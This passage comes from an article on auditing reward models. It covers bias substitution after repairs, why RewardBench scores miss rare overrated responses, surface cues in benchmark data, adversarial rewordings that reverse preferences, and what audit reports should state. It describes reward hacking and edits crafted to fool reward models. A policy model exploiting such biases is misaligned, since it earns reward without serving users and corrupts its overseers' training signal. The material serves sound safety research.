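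The right strength of correction also differs between models. Fein and colleagues measured how well each reward model's preference for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence correlated with whether the answer was correct. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B. Applying half the correction left Skywork-V2-8B's correlation unchanged.

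A repair can also replace one bias with a related one, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Suppose lists and headings always appear together in the original preference data, and the reward model gives 0.6 points for lists. Developers add repair pairs in which the rejected response has a list but no heading. The reward model can fit these pairs by moving the 0.6 points from lists to headings, which fits the original comparisons just as well. The reward model would then pass a test for list bias, but a policy could still earn the same undeserved reward by using headings.

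The repaired model may also inherit the judge's preferences. GPT-4o both writes He and colleagues' repair pairs and checks whether the human-preferred response is still better. If adding flattery to a rejected response makes GPT-4o rate it as better, the check discards the pair, so the repair data lack examples of the flattery that misleads the judge. CROME similarly relies on Gemini to determine which qualities matter. The reward models trained with CROME beat Gemini on RewardBench, which the researchers take as evidence that they were not simply copying it, but they could still have copied a preference that RewardBench doesn't test.

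### Searching again after a repair

After a repair, developers should first measure the original attribute again on new prompts, including some where the attribute is useful. This checks whether the repair worked, but it can't show whether another bias has replaced the original one, so developers then need to run a new search for biases.

The new search for biases needs fresh prompts because the repaired model may have learned to handle the old ones. It also needs a different judge. If the first judge selected the repair data, training has pushed the reward model towards that judge's judgments, and the two will disagree less often even where both are wrong. A judge from another model family, combined with some human votes, is more likely to expose the errors they now share.

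Further tests in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggest that changing the rewriter matters too, because the repairs had partly learned patterns specific to the edits used in training. The share of preferences restored by the added layer fell from 81% to 69% when the researchers used stock phrases absent from its training data. A detector for paraphrases that reverse a preference was 95% accurate on those written by GPT-4o, which also wrote its training examples, but 73% accurate on those written by Claude.

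Bukharin and colleagues' attacker also failed after two rounds, but they had trained the reward model on that kind of attack. Their method still misses responses that all its reward models overrate. An attribute search on the repaired model, with a language model as the judge, would test for some of those responses.

### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

Skywork-V2-8B led RewardBench 2 even though it favours triple spaces and Fein and colleagues found biases in it about length, doubt and agreement with the user. These biases are compatible with its score because a benchmark measures how often a reward model ranks a fixed set of pairs correctly, while training pushes a policy towards whatever responses score highest.

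Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in every 1,000. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2% of the time, so the fault can lower benchmark accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if developers sample 1,000 responses and keep the highest-scoring one, the sample has a 63% chance of including an overrated response, which will probably be the one they keep. Reinforcement learning can also make such responses more common.

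In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, the retrained reward model scored 84.0% on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.3%, yet policy training stayed stable two to three times as long with the retrained model. Bukharin and colleagues argue that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to see how long a policy can train against it before reward hacking begins.

Benchmark scores are still informative when the gaps are larger. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, RewardBench scores were 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for CROME. The policies trained with them ranked in the same order, with length-adjusted win rates of 52.4%, 56.2% and 59.9%. Three models are too few to say how reliable the relationship is. The policy matters as well, and a score for the reward model alone cannot capture its effect. Fein and colleagues cite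 earlier work by the creators of RewardBench 2, who got better results when the reward model and the policy came from the same base language model.

### Surface clues in the benchmark itself

A reward model may also answer benchmark questions correctly for poor reasons. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches data sets for superficial features that predict the label. A language model proposes features as short pieces of code, such as a test for more than a certain number of list items. A program then checks whether each feature predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another.

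They ran this search on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

- In the part on staying focused, length and formatting were the main clues to the rejected response.
- In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label almost perfectly. Its odds ratio was 161, meaning that the odds of the associated label were 161 times higher when the phrase was present.
- In the factuality part, headings were informative, and in the mathematics part an instructive opening was.
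- In the part where several answers are equally good, length still had an odds ratio of 2.
- In the part on precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed.

A reward model could therefore get many safety questions right by rewarding apologies. The leading models may not do so, since Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model for these clues. In their experiments on detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, one feature had an odds ratio of 10, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it. Some of the clues are also legitimate, because a refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request.

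An auditor can test whether a reward model uses such a clue by editing the responses it scores. Removing the apology from correct refusals, and adding one to harmful answers that still comply, would show how much the safety score depends on the apology. A simple scorer that uses only length, formatting and refusal phrases would give a useful baseline. If it gets 70% of a benchmark right, a reward model that gets 80% is only 10 points better than a scorer that ignores the rest of the response.

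### Small edits that reverse a correct preference

Small changes of wording can easily reverse the preferences of the same top-ranked reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested Skywork-V2-8B on 2,312 human-labelled pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic's public data. Its preference matched the human label on 61.9% of them. For those pairs, GPT-4o reworded the five most influential tokens in each response, up to 15 times, which reversed 41% of the correct preferences. Adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 36%.

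By these figures, the reward model agreed with people and kept its preference after rewording on only about 37% of the pairs (61.9% × 0.59). You couldn't predict this from its 87.0% accuracy on RewardBench 2, partly because the harmlessness pairs are harder and their human labels are noisy.

The 41% figure is a worst case, because the procedure kept searching for wording that would fool the model. Random paraphrases would reverse far fewer preferences. Some rewordings also changed the tone. In one example, the better response to a user who feels happier when drunk said that alcohol "is something you use to calm down". The reworded version opened with "Wow" and called alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", which a reader might reasonably like less. Human votes on the altered pairs would show how many of the reversals were errors.

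Unlike the biases that an attribute search finds, each of these failures depends on a particular combination of words in one pair, and there may be no short description that covers them all. If rewording raises the score as often as it lowers it, R(A) will be near zero for every attribute an auditor could name, even though individual preferences remain fragile.

### What a clean audit shows

If an audit finds no biases, its strongest evidence is about the attributes it tested. Suppose adding bold text changes the reward by 0.1 ± 0.2 points. Then an average effect above 0.3 points is unlikely for prompts and edits of that kind. The result is weak evidence about prompts on other topics, and no evidence about attributes the search never proposed.

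How much reassurance the whole search gives depends on how often it would have found a serious bias. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a reward model has one on a given topic, and the search would find it 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a bias remains is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55%.

A search that would find 95% of such biases would lower it to 17%. An auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting known biases, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did for their proposal step, but the test should cover the whole search and include biases involving strange attributes. Even then, the estimate applies only to biases that the judge would recognise.

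A clean audit is therefore a reason to go on to a training run, but the policy still needs monitoring. The audit also applies only to the version of the reward model that was tested, because any further fine-tuning can bring back an old bias or introduce a new one, as the fall in sycophancy scores after training on ordinary data suggests.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an audit only if they know how hard it looked and what it would have missed. A useful report gives:

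- **The reward model:** its exact version, and the standard deviation of its scores on ordinary responses, so that readers can interpret an effect of 1 point.
- **The prompts:** the topics, the number of prompts, where they came from, and which ones the auditor kept back for the final test.
- **The judge:** its version and instructions, how it handled order and ties, and how often it agreed with people on attributes like those in the report.
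- **The rewriters:** which models made the edits, how many words they added, and the results for each one separately.
- **The candidates:** how many the search measured, how many reached the final test, how many passed, and whether the reward model and the judge had to disagree about the same rewriter's edits.
- **The confirmed effects:** R(A) and J(A) for each attribute with their margins of error, the topics where the effect appears or reverses, and a few randomly chosen pairs.
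- **The negative results:** attributes that failed the final test, topics where the search found nothing, and the share of planted biases that it recovered.
- **Training and repair:** whether a policy picked up each attribute, what the developers changed, and what a new search found afterwards.
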